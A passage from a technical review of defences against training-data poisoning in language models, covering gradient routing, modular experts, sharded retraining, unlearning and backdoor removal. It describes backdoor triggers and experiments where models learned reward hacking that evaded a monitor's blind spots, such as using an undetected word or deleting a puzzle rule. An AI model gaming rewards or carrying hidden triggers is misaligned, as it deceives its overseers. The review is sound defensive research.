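leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need for the same Spanish loss ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens

When a fifth of the Spanish text had no label, the masked model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was 0.7%. Leakage stayed at or below 2% until more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

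Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Shilov and colleagues contrast this with backdoors, which take a nearly constant number of poisoned documents to plant, so filters must catch a larger share of the poison as the corpus grows. This is encouraging, but 64 million parameters is tiny for a language model, and most kinds of text are harder to tell apart than English and Spanish.

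Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tried a related design on more realistic subjects in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They added a small module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A larger core stayed active for all text. Training on text labelled with one of these subjects always changed that subject's module, but changed the core only some of the time (half the time in a model with 800 million parameters). Deleting a module then gave much the same result as training a separate model without that subject.

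The researchers repeated the experiment with labels on only half of the training data. Unlabelled text could change the core and all four modules. With the modules for the unwanted subjects deleted, the model's loss on those subjects matched that of an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training. With filtering, it matched that of an ordinary model that had completed 85%. Even the modular design therefore left much ability on the unwanted subjects, though some of it was probably general skill at predicting English or code.

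With complete labels, the modular design's results stayed close to those of filtering from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the researchers trained the two largest sizes only once. They measured only loss, and they don't know whether the separation would survive the fine-tuning that turns a model into a chatbot.

### Moving knowledge inside a finished model

These methods require training a new model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method that starts with an already trained mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks called experts. For every token, a router scores the experts and uses only those with the highest scores. In two of the three models the researchers tested, the router picks 8 of 256 experts.

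They first looked for the experts that a layer used more often for hazardous text than for general text. They copied the eight with the largest difference, added the copies to the layer as new experts, and weakened the originals. They then continued training with this rule:

- Hazardous text changes the new experts and the routers.
- General text changes the original experts and the routers.

All other parameters stay fixed. This gradient mask controls where the model can store what it learns.

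The other mask controls which experts the model can use. On general text, the program sets the router's scores for the new experts to minus infinity before it picks the top eight, so only the original experts process that text. The original experts also get no further training on hazardous text, so their knowledge of it tends to fade.

The router has no such mask when people use the full model, so the researchers added two penalties to the loss. One applies when the new experts get too little weight on hazardous text or too much on general text. The other pushes the new experts' scores on general text below the cut-off for selection.

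After deleting the new experts, the researchers applied a light round of RMU to the rest of the model. The table gives accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology on which guessing scores 25%. For the last column, they fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions.

| Model | Original | New experts deleted | After cleanup | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
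| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 55.0% |
| Gemma 4, 26 billion parameters | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 41.3% |

Deletion alone left most of the hazardous knowledge in place, and much of the reduction came from the cleanup. Deletion still contributed, because the same cleanup without it left Qwen3.5 at 41.6%. The choice of experts also mattered. In Intern-S2, deleting the new experts lowered the score by 15 points, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen original experts barely changed it.

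According to the paper's abstract, Qwen3.5 lost less than 3 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. That figure compares the cleaned model with and without its new experts. Compared with the original model, the loss was 5.2 points, from 82.4% to 77.2%. Gemma 4 lost 5.6 points. More than half of the drop was in biology and health questions, which make up only 15% of the test. In a separate cybersecurity experiment, Gemma 4's score on school maths problems fell from 71.4% to 53.6%, but fine-tuning brought it back to 69.9%.

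The most interesting result for poisoning is that the new experts seem to have taken up much of the relearning during fine-tuning without any labels to direct it. The researchers put the experts back before fine-tuning and deleted them again afterwards. Qwen3.5 then scored 42.8% on hazardous biology, compared with 63.0% when they fine-tuned it without putting the experts back. They had applied no masks and had removed the life-science material from the instructions.

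### Unwanted behaviour and monitors with blind spots

A poisoner can study a filter and write text that it misses. A similar problem arises in reinforcement learning with reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing the task as intended. If developers use a monitor to detect and penalise reward hacking, the model may learn to do it in ways the monitor can't detect.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu et al., 2026) describes a simple example. A model got one point for naming the colour of a banana, plus a tenth of a point for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". A monitor detected all of these words except "indeed". When the researchers penalised the words it detected, the model learned to write "indeed" every time.

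Their alternative, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor to decide which parts of the network to update. They freeze the original model and add two small sets of neurons, or adapters, to each layer, one permanent and one removable. If the monitor flags an attempt, they update only the removable adapter and double its gradient. Otherwise they update both. They also train the permanent adapter alone on tasks that offer no chance to cheat. At the end, they delete the removable adapter.

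The experiment used a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, which had to write a program that solved an arithmetic puzzle and a test for that program. The monitor caught tests that the model had rewritten to always pass, but it missed every other kind of cheating, such as removing the rule that each number could be used only once. With a penalty, the model stopped faking the tests but removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. With GRAFT, it faked the test in up to 38% of attempts before the removable part was deleted and almost never cheated afterwards. It also solved about 16 percentage points more of the honest puzzles than before training.

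In a larger experiment, researchers used GRAFT to train a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the recordings contained cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. When later told to cheat, the model cheated on none of 99 tasks. A model trained on perfectly filtered recordings cheated on roughly 30%, about as often as before training, so GRAFT had suppressed an ability that the model already had. Without the instruction to cheat, GRAFT's benefit was unclear, because most methods kept cheating below about 5% and the same adapters without routing solved more tasks. The researchers trained only one model with each method.

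Models trained with GRAFT also often did worse at the intended task than models trained with penalties. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes stores useful skills in the removable adapter and loses them when that adapter is deleted. When they left out the extra training of the permanent adapter, performance fell almost to zero in two of six toy tasks.

### Absorption

Poisoned text is unlabelled, so a developer who finds only some of it needs the effects of the rest to be confined to the reserved part of the network too. Cloud and colleagues proposed that this can happen automatically, through an effect they called absorption. Once labelled examples have trained the reserved part to handle a certain kind of text, unlabelled examples of the same kind may mostly change that part as well.

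A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a piece of gibberish activates one unit in the reserved part with strength 3 and one in the main part with strength 1. With plain gradient steps, the change to the weight leading out of each unit is proportional to the unit's activity. The effect of that weight on the prediction is proportional to the activity too. The two units therefore share the correction in the ratio

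3² : 1² = 9 : 1

The reserved unit takes up 90% of what the model learns from the gibberish, although nobody labelled it.

Shilov and colleagues tested for absorption in their bilingual model by running new stories through it without masks and measuring the size of the gradients relative to the size of the parameters. Spanish stories produced larger gradients in the reserved part and English stories in the main part, as absorption predicts. But the main part received gradients of similar size from both languages, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. The researchers suspect that the direction of the gradient matters as well as its size.

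Low leakage could also have the same cause as the success of inoculation prompting. If the reserved part already makes the model predict a bad example well, as the instruction does in inoculation prompting, there is little left for any parameter to learn from that example. Ward and colleagues list this and absorption as possible explanations for GRAFT. They add a third that applies only to reinforcement learning, which is that a model already earning its reward by detectable cheating has less to gain from other kinds of cheating.

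Their evidence is inconclusive. GRAFT did better than a method that trains the removable adapter first and then freezes it, so small losses alone may not explain its performance. But in exploratory runs on toy tasks, the gradients did not separate strongly between the two adapters, and they call their evidence for absorption weak. Roland and colleagues also attribute their result with half the labels to absorption, but have not tested that explanation directly.

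Part of the mechanism is easier to see in a mixture-of-experts model, where an expert gets no gradient from a token unless the router selects it for that token. Routing hazardous text to the new experts therefore directs the learning there too. This fits what happened when Jin and colleagues put those experts back before fine-tuning.

Under any of these explanations, the unlabelled poison has to resemble the labelled poison in some way that the network picks up. Random bytes look much the same from one website to another, but false statements are harder to isolate. A reserved part trained on labelled falsehoods about vaccines may learn about vaccines, or about the style of the sites that published them, and fail to absorb a false claim about the length of the Danube. It could also absorb true statements about vaccines, which the developer would then delete along with the false ones.

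### Keeping sources apart from the start

A developer who doesn't want to rely on absorption can give each data source its own part of the network before training begins. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) did this with a mixture-of-experts model so that organisations could contribute private data and withdraw it later.

The method starts with a model trained on public web text. The owner of another dataset copies that model's expert networks and trains the copies on the new data, while the original experts and all the shared parameters stay frozen. Because every owner trains alongside the same frozen model, the resulting experts can work together without joint training.

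The router stores a row of numbers for each expert, which starts as the average of the representations of sample documents from that expert's dataset. It chooses experts by comparing their rows with the representation of the current token. To withdraw a dataset, a developer deletes its expert and that expert's row in the router.

Shi and colleagues built models with up to 37 billion parameters, using seven datasets, including news, academic papers, computer code and Reddit posts, as stand-ins for private data. Combining the experts gave an average relative improvement of 41% over the public model across 31 tasks.

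Deletion here offers a stronger guarantee than gradient routing does. Reddit posts never change anything outside the Reddit expert, so deleting that expert removes everything the model learned from the dataset, including any poison nobody had noticed. But the developer can remove only whole datasets. If members of a Reddit forum plant an absurd story, the developer has to either lose every useful Reddit post along with it or retrain the Reddit expert without the story. Poison in the public web text ends up in the shared model, which no one can remove.

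Another way to keep text separate is to leave it outside the parameters altogether. A program stores the passages in a searchable collection and looks up relevant ones while the model is writing. In one simple design, the program combines two predictions:

p(next token) = λ × p(store) + (1 − λ) × p(model)

Here p(store) is based on what follows similar passages in the collection, and λ is its weight. Suppose λ is 0.25. If the store gives "Marseille" a probability of 0.8 as the capital of France and the model gives it 0.01, the combined probability is about 0.21. If deleting the false passages reduces the store's probability for "Marseille" to zero, the combined probability falls to 0.0075 without retraining.

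Deleting corrupted text from the store works only if the model has never trained on that text. Its parameters still have to be trained on some corpus, and any poison in that corpus stays when the developer cleans the store.

### Would filtering do as well?

Gradient routing and filtering both start with labels. If a developer can label nonsense, discarding it seems simpler than training a model on it and then deleting part of the network.

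In tests with Spanish stories, gradient masking removed the language better than filtering did, except when the filter caught all the Spanish, in which case the two did equally well. Gradient masking usually left the model slightly worse at English. Filters easily catch pages of random bytes, which nobody wants to keep, so there is little reason to use anything more complicated for them.

The case for confinement is stronger when labels are incomplete. Filters that miss fewer bad documents usually discard more good ones. Shilov and colleagues cite a filter for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous documents but removed more than 8% of the training data, and only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. With gradient masking, a developer can label only the clearest cases, leave doubtful documents unlabelled, and hope that absorption confines what the model learns from the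 bad ones to the removable part of the network. Deleting that part still removes what the model learned from good documents labelled by mistake.

Confinement also makes sense when the material has some use. Shi and colleagues suggest keeping toxic text available for research on detecting toxicity while switching it off for the general public. A company could do the same with clickbait or propaganda, giving its moderators a model that knows the material well. But a model may not learn a strictly confined subject well. Even before deletion, the Wikipedia model had a penalty of 85% on biology. A looser version, in which biology text could also change the embeddings and some other shared parameters, reduced this to 30%. However, deletion then raised the penalty to only 88%, compared with 99% in the strict version.

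Of the four kinds of corrupted text, junk is probably the best candidate for confinement because quality scores already label it roughly, although many documents fall between junk and good text, and some junk is useful. Removing a falsehood from a model's parameters, by either method, doesn't stop the model from repeating it when a search result puts it back in the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to have the same weakness with hazardous information.

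### Tests on poisoned text

The gradient-routing experiments described here removed biology, Spanish, hazardous knowledge and cheating, each a recognisable category with plenty of labelled examples. None of the experiments used deliberately poisoned text.

Suppose an attacker gets 1,000 documents with the same backdoor trigger into a corpus, and the developer finds 600 of them. Filtering those out leaves 400, more than the 250 that were enough to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If the 2% leakage from the Spanish stories applied here, confining the material would reduce the effect of those 400 to that of about 8. But that model had hundreds of millions of labelled Spanish tokens to learn from, while 600 poisoned documents of the length Souly and colleagues used contain about a million tokens. So few examples, scattered through an enormous corpus, may not make the reserved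 part of the network specialise. Filtering alone can be enough even if it misses some documents. If the attacker had planted only 250, removing 150 would have left 100, which was too few to create a backdoor at any model size tested.

Schoepf and colleagues (2025) designed a related method, Redirection for Erasing Memory, specifically for corrupted data. After training, it moves the corrupted material into newly added neurons. According to Shilov and colleagues, it still worked when the developer had found only half of the corrupted examples.

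The closest test on deliberately poisoned text is *Setting the Trap* (2023), which describes a defence for fine-tuning a language model to classify text. The attacker plants a backdoor by adding training examples that pair a trigger with a wrong label. The defender attaches an extra module, called a honeypot, to learn this link between trigger and label. Spotting a trigger is much easier than understanding a whole text, so the honeypot quickly learns the poisoned examples but hardly learns the real task. The defender can then steer the main model's training towards the clean examples.

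This defence doesn't require anyone to find the poison first, which makes it closer to a developer's real situation than most gradient-routing experiments. But it was built for classifiers, where every example has a single right answer, and it depends on the trigger being an easy shortcut. A fluent falsehood without a trigger offers no such shortcut, so there is no obvious reason a honeypot would learn it faster than the truth.

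## Finding and removing corruption after training

A developer who has neither filtered out the poison nor confined it to a removable part of the network may not discover it until the finished model gives bad answers. The most reliable fix is to retrain the model without the corrupted documents. Retraining only the part of the system that used them takes less compute, and unlearning usually takes even less. The simplest option is to keep training on clean text. The first three methods normally start from a list of corrupted documents, so the developer has to find them first.

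### Tracing an answer to its documents

Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if a training document were added or removed, without retraining the model, as *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains. The picture of the loss as a valley, used earlier for gibberish, shows how this works for a single parameter. Giving a document slightly more weight, ε, moves the parameter by about −εg/h, where g is the slope of the document's loss and h is the curvature of the total loss. If s is the slope of the suspicious answer's log-probability, then

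influence of the document on the answer ≈ −s × g / h

If s is 3 and h is 2, a document with g = −4 has an influence of 6, so giving it more weight makes the answer more likely. A document with g = 1 has an influence of −1.5, so giving it more weight makes the answer less likely. A program ranks the documents by influence, and people read the ones at the top.

In a real model, h becomes a table of curvatures, with an entry for every pair of parameters. A model with 7 billion parameters would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so practical methods approximate the table or compare gradients without it. The formula also assumes that training reached a minimum of the loss, which it often does not.

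*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) gives costs for ranking all 378,341 examples in one fine-tuning dataset for Olmo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model. Comparing gradients cost about $320, having a language model judge the examples cost $500, and a method based on the model's internal values cost $30. At the same cost per document, ranking the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's pretraining mix would cost roughly $2.7 million, $4.2 million and $250,000, respectively. The researchers checked their rankings by changing the suspect examples and repeating that stage of fine-tuning. Checking a pretraining document this way would cost as much as retraining the model.

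Researchers test tracing methods on documents they planted themselves. For *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), they fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on data that included backdoors or false knowledge, then measured how many of the highest-ranked examples were planted. *DataDignity* (2026) uses invented encyclopedia articles and counts a method as successful if some version of the right article is among its top few results.

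Even a very good score on such tests might not be enough for a pretraining corpus. If a method ranked all 250 documents behind a backdoor in the top 0.1% of 3.15 billion, the developer would still have 3.15 million documents to check, and only one in 12,600 would be poisoned. Different methods can also give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete view, and that people could choose whichever method supports their claim.

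Tracing also has to start from a bad answer, and the developer of a backdoored model won't see one until someone finds the trigger. Once the developer knows the trigger, an ordinary text search for it would take much less compute than influence estimates. False claims are harder to search for because an attacker can word them in many ways.

### Retraining all or part of the model

Retraining from scratch removes all the corruption only if every poisoned document has been identified, and it takes about as much compute as the original run. Restarting from a copy saved partway through helps only if the poison came late. If 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random, the first appears on average 0.4% of the way through training (1/251), so almost the whole run has to be repeated. A book that appears only once would come halfway through on average.

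Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed organising training so that deleting data means repeating only part of it. Their method is SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. Suppose a developer divides the data into ten shards, trains a separate model on each, and classifies inputs by a majority vote of the ten models. If the developer finds one poisoned document, only one model has trained on it, so the developer retrains that model and repeats one-tenth of the work.

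Slicing reduces the retraining further. The developer feeds each shard to its model in, say, ten slices and saves a copy of the model before each one. Removing the poisoned document then requires repeating 5.5 slices on average, or 5.5% of the whole job if every slice takes equally long.

The savings shrink quickly when there are more documents to remove. If k documents fall at random into ten shards, the expected number of models to retrain is

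10 × (1 − 0.9^k)

On average, the developer would have to retrain 1 model for one document, 6.5 for ten and 8.8 for twenty. With 250 documents, the developer would almost certainly have to retrain all ten models.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. Removing eight examples from a set of purchase records was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, removing 39 examples was only 1.36 times as fast, and the right label was among the system's top five guesses 19 percentage points less often. Starting from an already trained network reduced the accuracy loss to about 2 points, but if that network's training data contained poison, SISA would not remove it.

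The ImageNet result suggests why SISA is awkward for large language models. Each model would train on only a fraction of the text and so learn less, especially about rare subjects. The developer would also have to run every model for each token. A majority vote can't combine paragraphs the way it combines labels, though a language system could average its models' next-token probabilities instead. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) also had to combine models in other ways for tasks such as generating data. Recent work such as *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) still uses image classifiers.

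Sharding could help protect against backdoors by dividing the poisoned documents among several models. If an attacker plants 250 documents and the data is split among ten models, each would train on about 25. Souly and colleagues found that even 100 were too few to backdoor a model of any size they tested. This is only an inference, because Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for privacy and explicitly excluded poisoning.

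### Unlearning when all the poison is known

Unlearning changes the finished model directly. A standard form trains it to minimise

(average loss on text to keep) − β × (average loss on text to forget)

where β sets how much the forgetting counts. Suppose the text to forget says that Marseille is the capital of France and the text to keep says it is Paris. The minus sign makes each training step lower the probability of "Marseille", while the other term raises that of "Paris" and protects the rest of the model's knowledge.

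The loss on the text to forget grows without limit as the probability of that text approaches zero. It is 4.6 when "Marseille" has a probability of 0.01 and 9.2 at 0.0001. Training can therefore keep reducing the total by making the model worse, unless the other term is strong enough to prevent it. Lowering the probability of one sentence also doesn't determine what replaces it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding that models stopped producing the exact text they had unlearned but still produced paraphrases of it.

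In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each one every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computing power used for the original training. The models were an image classifier and a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2, fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews were positive. One attack on GPT-2 made the model give the attacker's answer for reviews containing a chosen word, such as "Disney". Another attack added slight random noise to the training examples, which barely affected accuracy but let the researchers test whether the finished model still carried traces of that noise.

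No method consistently matched retraining. Some methods removed the traces of noise from GPT-2 but failed against the attack that used a chosen word. One method, which adds noise during further training on clean data, lowered GPT-2's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Plain gradient ascent only raises the loss on the poison. Both it and the combined form above left the image classifier's accuracy no better than chance when used against an attack meant to make the classifier worse at everything.

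Further training on clean data did much better against that attack. When 2.5% of the images were poisoned, it raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for a retrained model. But it usually failed to remove targeted poison. In language models, further training on clean data has weakened some backdoors much more than others and only partly repaired the damage from junk tweets.

Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons for these failures. The first is that poison moves a model's parameters further than the same amount of ordinary data, so undoing it takes more training. The second is that poison moves them in directions that clean examples hardly affect, so training on clean examples does little to move them back. Tests on simpler models supported both ideas. The second also fits the behavior of backdoors, since clean text rarely contains the trigger.

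Later results on image classifiers are also mixed. *MUBox* (2025) tested removal methods with all the poisoned data identified and found that their success depended heavily on the type of attack.

### When some of the poison is missed

A search is unlikely to find every poisoned document. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters by poisoning image classifiers and giving each unlearning method only some of the bad examples. In one attack, the researchers added a small white patch to 500 of 50,000 training images and labelled them all as the same class. A model trained on these images learned to assign that class to any image with the patch.

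Retraining without the known poisoned images takes more compute than the other options, but it can still fail if some poisoned images haven't been identified. It had no effect on this backdoor until the researchers had identified at least 80% of the poisoned images, because the remaining ones were enough to plant it again.

One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), removed the backdoor with only 10% of the bad images identified. For each parameter, it computes

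importance ratio = sensitivity of loss on known bad data ÷ sensitivity of loss on other data

and shrinks the parameters with the highest ratios. The backdoor depended on a few parameters with extreme ratios, some around 800. SSD failed completely when the researchers had instead swapped the labels of many cats and dogs, because the effect was spread over many parameters and no ratio reached 200. It also made the ten-class model about 9 points less accurate on other images.

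These results suggest that a false fact, which may affect many parameters, could be harder to remove this way than a backdoor. The study did not test this on a language model.

Triantafillou and colleagues argue that researchers have been using "unlearning" for two different goals. They use "untraining" to mean removing the effect of the specific examples a developer lists, and reserve "unlearning" for removing everything the model learned from examples of that kind, including those not on the list. Suppose a corpus has 19,000 correct statements that Paris is the capital of France and 1,000 false ones that name Marseille, and the developer finds 100 of the false ones. If the model matches the proportions in its data, perfect untraining lowers the probability of "Marseille" from 5% to about 4.5%, while perfect unlearning lowers it to zero.

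Many methods aim only at untraining, so we should expect them to fail when the list of bad data is incomplete. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) still says that existing methods degrade rapidly when less than 80% of the bad data is known. On images, however, *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) reduced the average accuracy lost in removing poison from 5.68% with SSD to 1.41%. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) tests methods on random label errors, swapped classes and triggers, with between 10% and 100% of the bad examples known. Random errors are the hardest to generalise from, because nothing links the known ones to the rest.

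The most encouraging result for language models comes from *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026). Training a model to ignore one trigger could also disable others not used in that training. The experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and eight backdoors, each triggered by three unusual words. The backdoors made a model switch to French or German, write in capitals or lower case, describe something good or bad, or produce a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB".

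To remove a backdoor, the researchers continued training on web text and inserted its trigger into 1% of the samples, each time followed by the normal continuation. This took 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens. In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the two that changed capitalisation also suppressed the French one. Removing the "Bob" backdoor hardly affected the French one. The same amount of training on clean text alone had no effect, so forgetting doesn't explain these results.

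The effect also appeared in models whose French and German backdoors were planted during pretraining. But removing other kinds of backdoor did little to disable those that produced fixed sentences. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor usually disabled a second when removing either one changed the network's internal activity in much the same way.

The researchers suggest that developers plant backdoors of their own and then remove them, in the hope of disabling an attacker's too. Developers would then not need to find the poisoned documents or the attacker's trigger. However, all eight triggers had the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore any group of three odd words. The researchers warn that the effect may be weaker for triggers that differ in length, form or position, and that an attacker could design a backdoor to survive this kind of removal.

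### Hidden or removed

A model that no longer gives a false answer may still have the falsehood in its parameters. One way to check is to train it briefly on a small part of the material it was trained to forget and see whether the rest comes back. If it does, the unlearning probably hid the material instead of removing it.

*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) had models unlearn 10% of a dataset, then trained them on a tenth of the forgotten part and measured how easily they could complete an answer from its start. A model that had never trained on the forgotten part scored low throughout, which gives a standard for real removal. One version of NPO, an unlearning method based on gradient ascent, stayed close to that standard. With the usual form of RMU, which changes the internal values in a single layer, recall rebounded sharply.

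Most other tests are less encouraging. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model regained nearly all its performance on hazardous biology questions after 200 steps of fine-tuning, and that none of the methods tested was robust. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with gradient ascent or NPO quickly recovered what they had forgotten, while a newer method resisted recovery better, but not as well as retraining. Because that test trained the models on the forgotten data itself, some of the recovery may have been ordinary learning. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its own method also suffers in this kind of test.

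A model can pass the test because it is too badly damaged to relearn much. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found this in several versions of Llama 3.1 that seemed to resist relearning. Versions that still worked well recovered more of what they had lost. In the version treated with RMU, for example, relearning raised accuracy on hazardous biology and cybersecurity questions by 27 percentage points.

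*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) examines a secret that researchers had edited out of a model's answers. A classifier could still detect the secret perfectly from the model's internal values. Training on the secret brought it back in one to three steps, depending on where the researchers had made the edit. After 50 steps of training on related text that left out the secret, the edited model still gave it a probability below 0.3%.

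Fine-tuning can restore forgotten material even when the new text doesn't contain it. *BLUR* (2025) describes models that regained some biosecurity knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless, general text. *BLUR* concludes that the subject of the new text mattered most, but *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) points to its form. Text in the same format restored the forgotten answers even though it was about other people or things, and text about the same people or things in a different format did not. If so, fine-tuning on "What is the capital of Peru?" could bring back the corrupted answer "Marseille" to "What is the capital of France?"

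Almost all of this research concerns hazardous knowledge, private records or invented facts. Poison may be less likely to return than such material, since a developer would not deliberately train on it again and further clean text would support the correct answer. But anyone who can fine-tune an open model could try to restore a hidden backdoor. A developer who fine-tunes a model after unlearning should test it again. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests reapplying the same unlearning update after each round of fine-tuning, which takes little compute.

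### Comparing the options

The options differ greatly in how much a developer has to know. A developer who had already confined the effects of the corrupted text to reserved parameters could also delete those parameters.

| Option | What the developer must know | Cost | Damage to other knowledge | Evidence of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain from scratch | Nearly every bad document | A whole training run | Little or none | Complete if the list is; failed against an image backdoor with less than 80% known |
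| Retrain affected shards | Every bad document and its shard | One-tenth of the work for one document in ten shards; nearly all of it for many | Under 2 points on simple tasks, 19 on ImageNet | Complete if the list is; impractical so far for large language models |
| Unlearn the documents | All of them for most methods; 10% for SSD against one backdoor | Up to 10% of the original training in tests | From slight to total collapse | None of eight methods consistently matched retraining |
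| Train the model to ignore one trigger | One trigger, which the developer can plant | About 84 million tokens, plus the cost of planting it | Little on standard tests | Disabled some other backdoors with similar triggers |
| Train further on clean text | Nothing about the poison | Up to 10% of the original training in tests | Usually little | Repaired most general damage in an image classifier; unreliable against targeted poison |
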